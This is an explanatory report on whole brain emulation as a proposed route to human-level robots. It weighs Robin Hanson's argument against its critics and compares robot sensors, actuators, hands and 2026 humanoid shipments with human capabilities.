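# Whole brain emulation as a route to human-level robots

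## What a human-level robot needs and why copying a brain was proposed

A human-level robot is a machine with a body that can do nearly all the physical and mental work an ordinary person can do. Nobody has built one. It would need a mind, and whole brain emulation is one proposal for supplying it. The proposal is to scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a computer model of it, which would behave like the original because it reproduces the same internal causes. The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in artificial intelligence (AI) research before he turned to social science, made the case for this route in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The roboticist Hans Moravec projected the growth of computing power and estimated that human-level robots would arrive around 2040.

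In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk at a conference on the future of AI, the economist Hanson described a robot as a machine that comes out of a factory and can substitute wholesale for most of what people do on the job. A welding arm or a chess program fails this test, however well it performs, because its abilities are too narrow. The test doesn't specify what the robot looks like or whether it feels anything, but a roughly human shape has a practical advantage. Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues point out in *Technologies for Human/Humanoid Natural Interactions* that people have designed almost all their artefacts to be easy for humans to use. A humanoid can therefore work in the world as it stands.

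### The four parts

A human-level robot needs sensors, actuators, processors and software. Sensors turn light, sound, touch, force or position into signals. Actuators, such as motors, turn signals and energy into movement. Processors do the computing, and the software determines what they compute.

A robot washing a glass needs cameras that can find the glass among the suds and touch sensors in its fingers that register when it begins to slip. Its software has to recognise the slip and choose a force that holds the glass without cracking it, and its processors have to run that software fast enough for the motors to tighten the grip before the glass falls. A weakness in any one part limits the others, so fingers capable of fine movement are of little use if the robot cannot feel what it is holding.

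In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with vision, sound input and output, and dexterous manipulation, all controlled by a large parallel computer. They expected the robot to learn to think by building on its bodily experience, starting with simple tasks and moving to more abstract ones, and did not intend to program its mind in advance.

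A human-level robot needs software that can perceive and act as well as reason. Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* illustrated this with chess. Carnegie Mellon University had by then produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, provided that someone typed in the moves. Robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces on a board. Perceiving and acting had turned out to be much harder to program than playing the game. A human brain does all of this, which is part of the appeal of copying one. Hanson thought the brain was especially good, compared with the software people write, at dealing with the physical world.

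### What there is to copy

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down another fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, through which one neuron makes the next more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

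A connectome shows which cells connect to which, but it leaves a lot out. According to *State of Brain Emulation*, a 2025 survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, electron microscopy, the usual way of imaging synapses, records very little about the molecules present. Those molecules help to set how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which are often used interchangeably. They follow definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, and may use any internal process to do so. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail.

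One example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so more training on it cannot supply the missing memories.

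The "chosen level of biological detail" sets the standard for what counts as the same causes. A modeller might treat each neuron as a single point, divide it into compartments, or follow individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the extent to which connections change. They treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the real brain, as a separate measurement. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons.

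A human-level robot has to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. A simulation of a human worker that could do this would be enough, even if it did not emulate anybody. But engineers who copy a brain without understanding how it thinks have to get its internal causes right, because they do not know enough to repair the behaviour by hand.

### Three ways to get the software

Engineers could design the robot's intelligence themselves instead of copying a brain, an approach called direct coding. An extreme example is Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that its builders had been filling, mostly by hand, for 23 years when IEEE Spectrum published Hanson's article. Machine learning, which sets a program's internal numbers by training on data or practice, also belongs in this category because it doesn't involve scanning a brain. The label fits it less well, though, because engineers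 write the learning procedure and training produces the skill.

Learning from how the brain is organised is different from copying an individual brain. Researchers would find out how the brain's parts work together, for instance how vision guides the hand, and engineers would build software on the same principles. The software would resemble human brains in general but would not have any particular person's memories.

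To copy a specific brain, engineers need to know how each kind of cell behaves and how one person's cells connect, but they do not need to know why the whole arrangement can do arithmetic or recognise a face.

Writers divide the possible routes to human-level AI in different ways. Hanson's talk *The Age of Em* lists three: slowly accumulating better software, finding a grand theory of intelligence that would make everything easier, and moving the brain's own software onto a computer. His research proposal to the funder Open Philanthropy gives nearly the same list, but with a breakthrough in the architecture of minds instead of the grand theory. Neither lists the study of brain organisation as a separate route. *AI-GAs* (2019), a machine-learning paper, places that study within a "manual path", in which people take general principles from neuroscience or elsewhere and build them in whatever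 form works. Its other paths are algorithms that generate AI themselves and a "mimic path" that recreates animal brains as faithfully as possible. In *After Life*, written in 1989, Moravec counted only two approaches up to then: imitating the structure of nervous systems and imitating conscious reasoning.

The omission from Hanson's lists fits his 1994 essay, in which he expected people to gain a working knowledge of the brain's high-level organisation late, as one of the developments that might end the era of copied brains.

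### Hanson's argument

Hanson's 1994 essay asks what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds. It calls a copied brain an "upload", and one of its sections is titled "If A.I. Is Hard". By 2008 Hanson had gone further and guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind and copy the brain instead.

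The argument rests on five premises, which are claims of different kinds and can fail separately.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a mind is among the hardest of all design tasks | Pace of software | Engineers build machines that do most human work, with no brain copied |
| Computers as powerful as a brain arrive before anyone can design a mind | Hardware, set against software | A brain needs far more computing than expected, or capable software arrives first |
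| Small brain units have "good enough" models | Biology | Behaviour depends on details that the models leave out |
| A scan can record one brain's units, their states and their connections | Biology, and the instruments that measure it | Scans miss something that the models need |
| Whoever knows the language of a program can move it without understanding it | Biology: whether a brain resembles a program in this respect | Nobody can tell which features of the brain carry the "program" |

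In 1994, Hanson based his claim that a mind is hard to design mostly on his own experience. In a footnote, he described it as his impression from nine years of AI research and acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. He later added an informal survey of experts, from which he inferred that ordinary software would need centuries to reach human level. His position rests on the view, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, no single discovery can produce a mind, and people have to build the tools more or less one at a time. But his estimate of centuries no longer holds if one general method can produce most of the tools once it has enough data and computing power.

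Hanson expected economic growth and technical progress to produce computers roughly as powerful as a human brain well before anyone knew how to program them to match one. For one calculation, he assumed that running a brain model at normal speed would take 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He also suspected that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, if someone knew how to write the program.

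However, people who write software directly get the same fast computers, at the same time, as people who copy brains. Plentiful computing therefore favours copying only if it does not also make designing a mind much easier, and Hanson's argument depends heavily on this condition. He did acknowledge that software improves too, remarking that programmers in 1994 could get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than its first users had.

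The biological part of the argument concerns what Hanson called small brain units, which are synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Each has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. A modeller needs a rule for how a unit's state changes as signals reach it. Hanson gave two reasons for thinking that an adequate rule exists. First, ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a unit responds only to its surroundings. Second, brain states are stable against small disturbances. A person remains the same person through a mild fever, so a model whose errors are no worse than the fever's effects should also preserve the person. Hanson admitted that such a model might be hard to find. He called it extremely unlikely that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested.

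By 2008 he treated these models as the slowest part of the project. He wrote that cheap enough computers and scans might come in a few decades, and that models for every relevant type of neuron part could well take longer. Researchers already had sufficient models of some parts after only modest effort, and he saw no reason for the rest to be harder. He cited Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM that had modelled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat's cortex, and a Stockholm simulation with 8 million neurons. These simulations were large, but neither was a copy of one animal's brain that behaved like that animal, so they offer little support for the claim that the remaining parts will be easy to model.

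The two texts differ slightly on what the scan has to capture. In 1994 Hanson asked for each unit, its internal state and its connections. The 2008 version requires the exact location and type of each part of each neuron. This is closer to what a microscope can record, but it assumes that researchers can infer a part's state, such as the strength of a synapse, from its appearance. Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure among the unsolved problems.

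The argument for copying a brain depends on a comparison with porting, which means moving a program from one computer to another. Hanson explained it in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. To get an old computer's program onto a new one, you can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or you can write an emulator, software that makes the new computer respond to the program exactly as the old one did, and then move the program across without knowing how it works. For a brain, the cell models serve as the emulator and the scan supplies the program. Hanson argued that, with both of these and a fast enough computer, the model should respond to given inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain.

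The technology writer Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple*, rejected the comparison between emulating a brain and emulating a computer. Engineers build a digital computer to a specification that lists which details of its operation matter, so anyone writing an emulator can ignore the rest, such as the temperature of the chips. The brain has no such specification. In a related criticism, The New Atlantis said that advocates of brain emulation presume the mind runs on the brain in the way that each layer of a computer can run on a different layer beneath it.

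Hanson replied to Horgan that the brain, too, has an identifiable job, which is to process signals. People already use artificial replacements for some of the organs that exchange signals with it, without fully understanding how those organs work. Some years before that interview, Lee had argued in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that brains are among the many natural systems that computers simulate badly, and had given protein folding as an example. Since 2020, the machine-learning system AlphaFold has predicted the folded shapes of a great many proteins without modelling the physical process of folding. In the terms used by Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation and not an emulation, so it undercuts Lee's pessimism about computers but does not support Hanson's preferred route.

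Lee's objection shows that the builders would have to write the missing specification themselves, by finding out which details matter, but not that copying a brain is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues still regarded the question of which details matter as open in 2025. Besides neurons and synapses, their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond.

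*AI-GAs* raises a different objection. It argues that the mimic path is unlikely to be the fastest because those who follow it reproduce the brain's detail whether or not intelligence requires it, and so give up the efficiencies of abstraction. Hanson could accept this description and still dispute the conclusion, because leaving out unnecessary detail requires knowing which detail is unnecessary, and he expected that knowledge to come slowly. The disagreement is over how fast people can find principles of intelligence that work.

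Half-finished ordinary software is often useful, but Hanson acknowledged in *Robot Econ Primer*, on Overcoming Bias, that an almost-emulation probably has little use. In his 1994 essay, he expected most models that fall just short, for example by getting the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, to go mad or attempt suicide. A sound copy would also need some connection to the world, but Hanson thought an upload with very crude fingers and eyes or ears could write novels or do mathematics for a living. Such an upload would be a productive worker but still well short of a human-level robot, which has to see, hear and feel well enough to wash the glass.

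## Sensors: what a robot must see, hear and feel

Robot builders can use figures for the human senses as targets. Ordinary components already come close to these targets for vision, hearing, body position and balance, at least in the raw signal. Touch sensors do not, and roboticists disagree about how much that matters.

### Vision and hearing

Each human eye has about 100 million light receptors, and roughly 1 million nerve cells carry their output to the brain, according to *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020).

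Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, estimated how much information such cells send. They placed guinea pig retinas on an array of electrodes, showed them films that imitated natural motion and recorded the spikes. Depending on their type, the cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, where one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. The roughly 100,000 cells in one eye sent about 875,000 bits per second in total. A human eye has ten times as many cells, so it would send almost 9 million bits per second if they behave in the same way. The calculation treats every cell as an independent channel, but the cells send partly overlapping information, so the true figure may well be lower. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's internal activity, gives a figure of about 1 million bits per second.

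People see fine detail only at the centre of gaze. Each receptor there collects light from a patch about half an arcminute across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), according to *A Neural Computation for Visual Acuity in the Presence of Eye Movements*. Many of the people tested could tell a horizontal bar from a vertical one when the bar was only 1 or 2 arcminutes long.

A camera with a suitable lens can match this, but robot software usually discards most of the detail. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) used colour cameras that took about 30 images per second, then shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels before their control program processed it. If the camera covers 60 degrees, each pixel in the smaller image spans about 16 arcminutes.

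Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe current robot vision as slow, unable to perceive velocity and poor at fine detail. Many robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction into movements. One pass through the model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, and this processing is the bottleneck rather than the camera. To work around the delay, engineers have the model output half a second to two seconds of movement at once, but the robot then doesn't react to anything new it sees until the next batch.

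Hearing is easier to reproduce. Each human cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, has about 12,000 hair cells that pick up sound. A cheap microphone sampled 44,100 times a second captures frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz, slightly beyond the human range. Software that can follow one voice in a noisy kitchen is still hard to build.

### Body position and balance

Even with their eyes shut, people know where their limbs are. Sensors called muscle spindles respond to a muscle's length and stretch, and tendon organs respond to its tension. These sensors trigger fast reflexes. According to Zhang and Deng, the spinal reflex that pushes a displaced limb back takes about 30 milliseconds, and the brain's cortex adds to the response 20 to 30 milliseconds later.

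An encoder in each of a robot's joints measures the joint's angle. A 16-bit encoder divides a full turn into 65,536 steps of about 0.005 degrees, and a joint controller can read it up to 1,000 times a second. Robots measure force less well. In a conventional industrial arm, friction and inertia in the gearbox make the motor's current a poor guide to how hard the arm is pressing on something. Some newer arms, such as those made by Franka and KUKA, can sense torque in the joints, which solves much of this problem but makes the arms more expensive.

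The inner ear helps people balance by sensing rotation, tilt and acceleration. A robot measures the same quantities with an inertial measurement unit, a small package of gyroscopes and accelerometers. *Cutaneous afferent innervation of the human foot sole* (Strzalkowski, Peters and colleagues, 2018) describes how touch signals from the sole also help to control standing. Corniani and Saal estimate that each sole has about 4,000 touch fibres, most densely packed in the toes. A force sensor in a robot's ankle measures the load and where it is centred, but not the shape of what the robot is standing on.

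### Touch in skin and in machines

A young adult's skin has about 230,000 touch fibres, by Corniani and Saal's best estimate, and 17,000 of them serve the palm side of each hand. The hand has four types of touch fibre. Fibres that end in Meissner corpuscles respond only while the skin is moving and pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Fibres that end at Merkel cells also respond to steady pressure and convey form and texture. Deeper in the skin, Ruffini endings respond to stretch and Pacinian corpuscles to faster vibration.

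The fingertip has 141 Meissner fibres and about 70 Merkel fibres per square centimetre, compared with 25 and 10 in the palm. Counts of "receptors" can mislead because fibres branch. Each Meissner fibre serves about 40 corpuscles, so one hand has more than 155,000 Meissner corpuscles alone. Liu, John and Dahiya (2025), in *Cognizant and Socially Aware Robotics*, give 100,000 to 400,000 touch receptors for the whole body, which fits the number of fibres better than the number of endings.

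Touch is also quick. When an object slips, a reflex tightens the grip within about 75 milliseconds, sooner than any correction based on sight.

Robot touch sensors mostly work in one of four ways:

- A camera-based gel has a soft membrane with a small camera behind it. The camera films how the membrane deforms, and software converts the deformation into forces.
- A resistive sensor contains a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure.
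- A capacitive skin has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Pressure brings the layers closer together, so they store more charge at the same voltage.
- A magnetic sensor has magnets or magnetic particles in a soft material. Contact moves them, and nearby chips measure the change in the magnetic field.

In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) tested six sensors under the same conditions, including a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations through the fingertip. They pressed each sensor repeatedly with a motor and timed how long it took to reach 90 percent of its maximum reading. Four of the six show the trade-offs.

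| Sensor | Measuring points | Readings per second | Time to 90 percent | Measures sideways force | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based gel | 320 × 240 | 60 or 120 | 0.13 s | Yes | $965 |
| Resistive array | 12 × 32 | 20 to 100 | 0.17 s | No | $35 |
| Magnetic | 5 | 100 | 0.03 s | Yes | $35 |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 44,100 | 0.04 s | No | $27 |

The gel senses much finer detail than a fingertip. About 20,000 of its measuring points would fit in a square centimetre, compared with about 210 Meissner and Merkel fibres in a fingertip and only 25 points in the resistive array. But both of these sensors took longer to approach a full reading than a person takes to tighten a slipping grip. A controller can still react quickly by acting on a partial reading, though it then has less information. The magnetic sensor is fast but coarse, and iron objects and outside magnetic fields can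 disturb sensors of this type, as *PanoTac* (2026) acknowledges of its own magnetic fingertip. Zhang and Deng conclude that no family of sensors matches human skin on resolution, speed and force at once.

### Why touch lags behind vision

*Tactile Robotics* (2025), a history of the field, calls the period from 1995 to 2010 a winter for touch research. It quotes a 2008 review that attributed this partly to the lack of a touch equivalent of the camera chip. Touch involves shape, texture, friction, force and temperature, and a touch sensor is directly exposed to wear, whereas a camera chip measures only light and is protected behind a lens.

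*Vibro-Sense* (2026) describes electronic skins as expensive and easily damaged by routine contact. Yang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute found that a replacement pad's baseline readings differ from those of the worn pad, so a control program trained on the old pad may misread the new one.

Wiring is the main obstacle to covering a robot's body with touch sensors. Resistive and capacitive arrays are the usual choice for large areas because they are fairly cheap to make and extend, according to the survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), but every patch adds bulk and weight in cables, circuit boards and connectors. *Scaling Fabric-Based Piezoresistive Sensor Arrays for Whole-Body Tactile Sensing* (2025) describes a robot with 6,144 resistive sensing points on its upper body and all the power and data wiring run down a single channel in each arm. This is an advance over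 sensing only at the fingertips, but the number of sensing points is still a small fraction of the 230,000 fibres in human skin.

Camera-based gels are even harder to spread over a body. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) calls whole-body coverage a grand challenge, because engineers would have to tile many units and then transmit and process all their images. *Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception* (2025) considers it more realistic to combine flexible sensors on curved surfaces, stretchable ones at the joints and high-resolution ones on the fingers. Liu and colleagues would also process signals close to the skin and send on only the results, as the body does.

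### The data rate of a humanoid

The following sum is for a plausible humanoid with four cameras, ten fingertips that each carry a resistive array, and 40 joints.

| Part | Assumptions | Raw data, million bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 4 × (640 × 480 pixels) × 24 bits × 30 per second | 885 |
| Hands | 10 × (32 × 16 points) × 8 bits × 100 per second | 4 |
| Joint encoders | 40 × 16 bits × 1,000 per second | 0.6 |
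| Total | | about 890 |

*Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for all of a person's incoming nerves together. The robot's total is about 90 times larger. Fingertips with camera-based gels like the one in the *TacO* tests would add about 1.1 billion bits per second, bringing the total to 2 billion. The nerve estimate is very rough, since two human eyes alone would exceed it at the rate scaled up from the guinea pig.

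The robot's total counts every pixel, although neighbouring pixels and successive images are mostly alike, while the nerve figure describes signals that the retina has already compressed. The two figures therefore do not show that the robot senses more than a person does. A fairer comparison is with the light that reaches the retina, which *The restless brain* puts at around 10 billion bits per second, more than ten times the robot's total.

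This robot has 240 camera pixels for every touch point, while a person has about nine optic nerve fibres for every touch fibre in the skin. Pixels and fibres are not equivalent units, but the gap is large enough to show that a typical robot gets little of its information from touch.

### How good the senses have to be

Some work needs little sensory detail. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports Zheng and Meister's finding that the information that changes the outcome of a human task flows at only about 10 bits per second, across activities as different as typing and remembering. In typing, the choice of key affects the outcome, but pressing it slightly harder does not. This supports Hanson's view that crude senses would be enough for a copied brain that writes or does mathematics. He expected that copies would need more advanced artificial bodies, or virtual reality, to become productive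 in most other trades. Small differences in force matter more in physical work such as washing a glass, which a robot can break by pressing slightly harder.

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that skilled handling depends on a rich sense of touch. He wrote that machine learning had succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record and reproduce all three while preserving what mattered in the signal. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Yet the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla were training their robots on video of people doing chores, which does not capture the forces involved. Brooks predicted that humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years from profitable use.

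His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The demonstration shows how much fingertip touch contributes to speed and fluency. It doesn't show that the task is impossible without it, because she did light the match, and she could still feel the rest of her hand.

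Tesla and Figure did not reply when a columnist in Gulf Today asked them to respond to Brooks. Physical Intelligence, a company that relies on cameras, has since come close to answering him. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had set 15 household challenges for robots and thought several would require a sense of force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported in 2026 that the company had completed 11 of them within months without force sensing. Its robots spread peanut butter and turned a key in a lock. Holson explained that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers and the object deforming, and the control program can infer the force from that. He cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

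The results also show that robots relying on cameras are still far from reliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported an average success rate of 52 percent. Holson cautioned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

Controlled comparisons published in 2026 help decide between the two positions. The Toyota experiment trained the same kind of control program on the same demonstrations, with and without a wrist camera and with and without touch. The robot always kept its other cameras. Each figure is a success rate over 60 trials.

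| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although the difference for the plug was too small to be statistically reliable. When the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box, touch made no difference. The experiment used one type of robot, one type of touch sensor and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not apply to other robots.

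Adding touch can even make a robot perform worse, and a sensor that is better on paper does not guarantee a better robot. In a pick-and-place test, Zorin and colleagues found that a contact microphone raised successes from 13 to 18 out of 20, while a camera-based gel lowered them from 19 to 16. With so few trials, part of this may be chance.

A robot may also need touch more while it is learning than while it is working. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, first trained a control program that used touch, then trained a camera-only program to imitate its actions. On four real tasks, the imitator succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary camera-only program and 76.25 percent for the program that used touch. Each average covers only 80 trials, so the imitator had just three fewer successes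 than the program that used touch. This supports Brooks's complaint about training on video alone, but it weakens the case for covering every working robot in delicate sensors.

A robot hand may not need 17,000 sensing points. According to *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, the information from the two fine-grained types of nerve fibre rises with their density and then levels off, at a point that depends on what the finger is feeling. Builders might therefore get most of the benefit from fewer sensors, if they are fast and durable.

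Brooks was too pessimistic about what cameras can do, but the best robot in the Toyota experiment still failed to get the marker out of the bag almost one time in five. A copied brain would start with an advantage over these robots because its original had already learned to handle objects, but the original learned with a full set of touch fibres. With crude fingers, the copy would probably struggle as the woman with the numbed fingertips did when she tried to pick up a match, even though she knew exactly how to light one.

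## Actuators: muscles, hands and energy

Engineers who develop a new actuator usually compare it with skeletal muscle. Muscle is the best actuator on few individual measures, but its all-round performance is excellent, according to *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots*. Riener, Rabezzana and Zimmermann (2023), in *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, put the steady power output of the biceps at 50 watts per kilogram and its peak at 100 to 400. Muscle with a cross-section of one square centimetre can pull steadily with about 10 newtons, enough to hold up a one-kilogram weight, and briefly with 35 newtons.

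Muscle is also soft, and the tendons that join it to bone stretch like springs, so a limb gives a little when it hits something. The Achilles tendon stores energy while the foot carries the body's weight and releases it when the toes push off. Muscles work in opposing pairs, and a person can stiffen a joint by tensing both muscles in a pair. Muscle heals after injury, and because it constantly regenerates, it can contract about a billion times in a lifetime.

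*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) counts 106 rotational degrees of freedom in the human body (independent ways its joints can turn), plus four sliding ones in the shoulders. Each hand has 20 of the rotations and the toes of each foot have 14, which leaves 38 for the rest of the body. A robot could manage without most of the toes.

Sunbeam also gives targets for strength and speed, based on a man weighing 75 kilograms. His ankle delivers 190 to 260 watts when he pushes off in walking. His knee needs a torque (turning force) of 225 to 255 newton-metres to lift a box from the floor, and his fingers can open and close four to six times a second. Makers often advertise a motor's peak torque and top speed, but a motor cannot deliver both at once. Sunbeam therefore counts a joint as human-level only if it matches human torque and power at the same angle and speed, and can sustain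 them without overheating.

### Motors, fluids and artificial muscles

The figures for electrohydraulic muscle in this table come from the paper on HASEL muscles, and the others from Riener and colleagues.

| Actuator | Power per kilogram | Force per square centimetre | Efficiency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human muscle | 50 W steady, 100–400 W peak | 10 N steady, 35 N peak | 40% | Tires |
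| Electric motor | 312 W | Depends on the gears | Up to 96% | Weight of gears, heat at high torque |
| Hydraulic cylinder | 817 W | 2,000–3,000 N | 53% | Pump, valves and seals |
| Air-powered muscle | 350 W | 70–120 N | 49% | Compressor |
| Shape memory alloy | 50,000 W | 20,000 N | 1–10% | Waste heat |
| Electrohydraulic muscle | 360 W peak | 30 N | Up to 21% | Short life |

Most of these devices beat muscle on power and force, but the power figures leave out the batteries, pumps, compressors, gears and cooling that a working robot must carry. Muscle needs a supply system too, the heart and lungs. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) instead ranks muscle above motors, giving about 500 watts per kilogram for muscle and 100 for the direct-current motors used in robot hands. Its muscle figure is higher than even the peak range given by Riener and colleagues, so the advantage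 of motors depends a good deal on which motor and which muscle an engineer compares.

An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, so a gearbox trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor but with a hundred times the torque, minus friction losses. Gears with high ratios have been the default in humanoids since the mid-1980s, according to *Bipedal Humanoid Hardware Design* (2021). They make a joint strong but hard to push back. The motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. If such an arm bumps into somebody, it does not give way as a human arm would.

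Many newer robots use quasi-direct drive, which combines a large motor with a gear ratio below 10 to 1. A ratio of 6 multiplies the motor's inertia by only 36, so the joint yields when pushed, and the controller can estimate contact force from the motor's current. However, the motor has to supply more of the torque, which takes more current. The heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) lists overheating and strain on the power electronics as the main drawbacks of this design. Pure direct drive has no gears and needs an even larger motor for the same torque.

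Each joint motor in one small research humanoid costs $545 and produces a peak torque of 40 newton-metres but is rated for only 18, according to *AGILOped* (2025). A person's knee needs about six times that peak torque to lift a box. Gearboxes also waste some energy. The 3D-printed gearbox tested in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) was about 90 percent efficient in most conditions, but less efficient at high torque and speed, where it heated up.

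Hydraulic actuators pump oil into a cylinder to push a piston. They are very strong for their size and can hold a heavy load without damage. The robot maker Boston Dynamics built a miniature power unit into its hydraulic Atlas, which was 1.5 metres tall, weighed 80 kilograms and performed gymnastics. But hydraulic systems need pumps, valves and seals, which add weight and can leak. The Atlas that the company presented at a trade show in 2026 is fully electric.

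Air-powered muscles shorten when compressed air inflates them. They are soft, but *Design and Force/Angle Independent Control of a Bionic Mechanical Ankle* points out that their compressors are heavy and bulky. Shape memory alloys contract when heated, but they waste at least 90 percent of the energy put into them.

Electrohydraulic muscles, also known as HASEL actuators, are flexible pouches of insulating liquid with electrodes on the outside. A high voltage pulls the electrodes together, which squeezes the liquid to one side and changes the pouch's shape. A June 2026 review, *Artificial Muscles*, ranks these above other artificial muscles for mechanical performance, although their force is fairly low. One unit of a common type pulls with 15 to 40 newtons, compared with over 200 for a human muscle of similar shape, according to *Bioinspired activation strategies for Peano-HASEL artificial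 muscle*. They also wear out quickly. The best have lasted a little over a million cycles, which a leg taking 5,000 steps a day would reach in about 200 days.

### Hands

Many of the muscles that move a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on the bones through tendons. Robot builders can do the same with motors and cables, which keeps the fingers slim and light. But cables stretch and rub, and every independent movement needs a motor. A tendon-driven hand takes 15 or 16 small motors, according to an executive at the Chinese motor maker Leili cited in Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026). If each motor drives one movement, such a hand has about three quarters of the 20 degrees of freedom in a human hand.

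Durability is a bigger problem. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough robustness, force and lifetime for industrial work. Factories mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Schunk, a German company, sells more than 1,000 varieties of the parallel-jaw gripper. Brooks says that none of the many human-like hands he knows of, built over several decades, led to a design in practical use.

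A long trial at a car factory partly answers him. Figure, whose humanoids have fingered hands, ran an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina. *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. This was useful work, but the robots did the same job throughout. A full-time employee would have worked about 1,900 hours in the same period.

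### Humanoid bodies in 2026

Factories now make humanoids in large numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, of which Figure and Tesla each accounted for a few hundred at most. Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two:

- The research firm Smart Analytics Global put worldwide shipments at about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).
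- Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000.
- The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

Robots have fallen in price and now cost about as much as a car or less. The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500. The Norwegian company 1X sells its 30-kilogram household robot, NEO, for $20,000. PrimeBOT, another Chinese maker, completed its 10,000th "personal robot" in November 2026 and charges from 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Makers say the battery lasts about two hours in the G1 and four in NEO, Atlas and Apptronik's Apollo.

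How much a robot can carry depends heavily on its form. Among the older machines that Riener and colleagues compared, the two-legged TORO (2013) could carry 10 kilograms, while Handle (2019), which had wheels on its legs, could carry 45-kilogram boxes.

Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of the new robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, which together received about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global reported that over 70 percent were for "industrial and commercial" use. The two findings may be compatible, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

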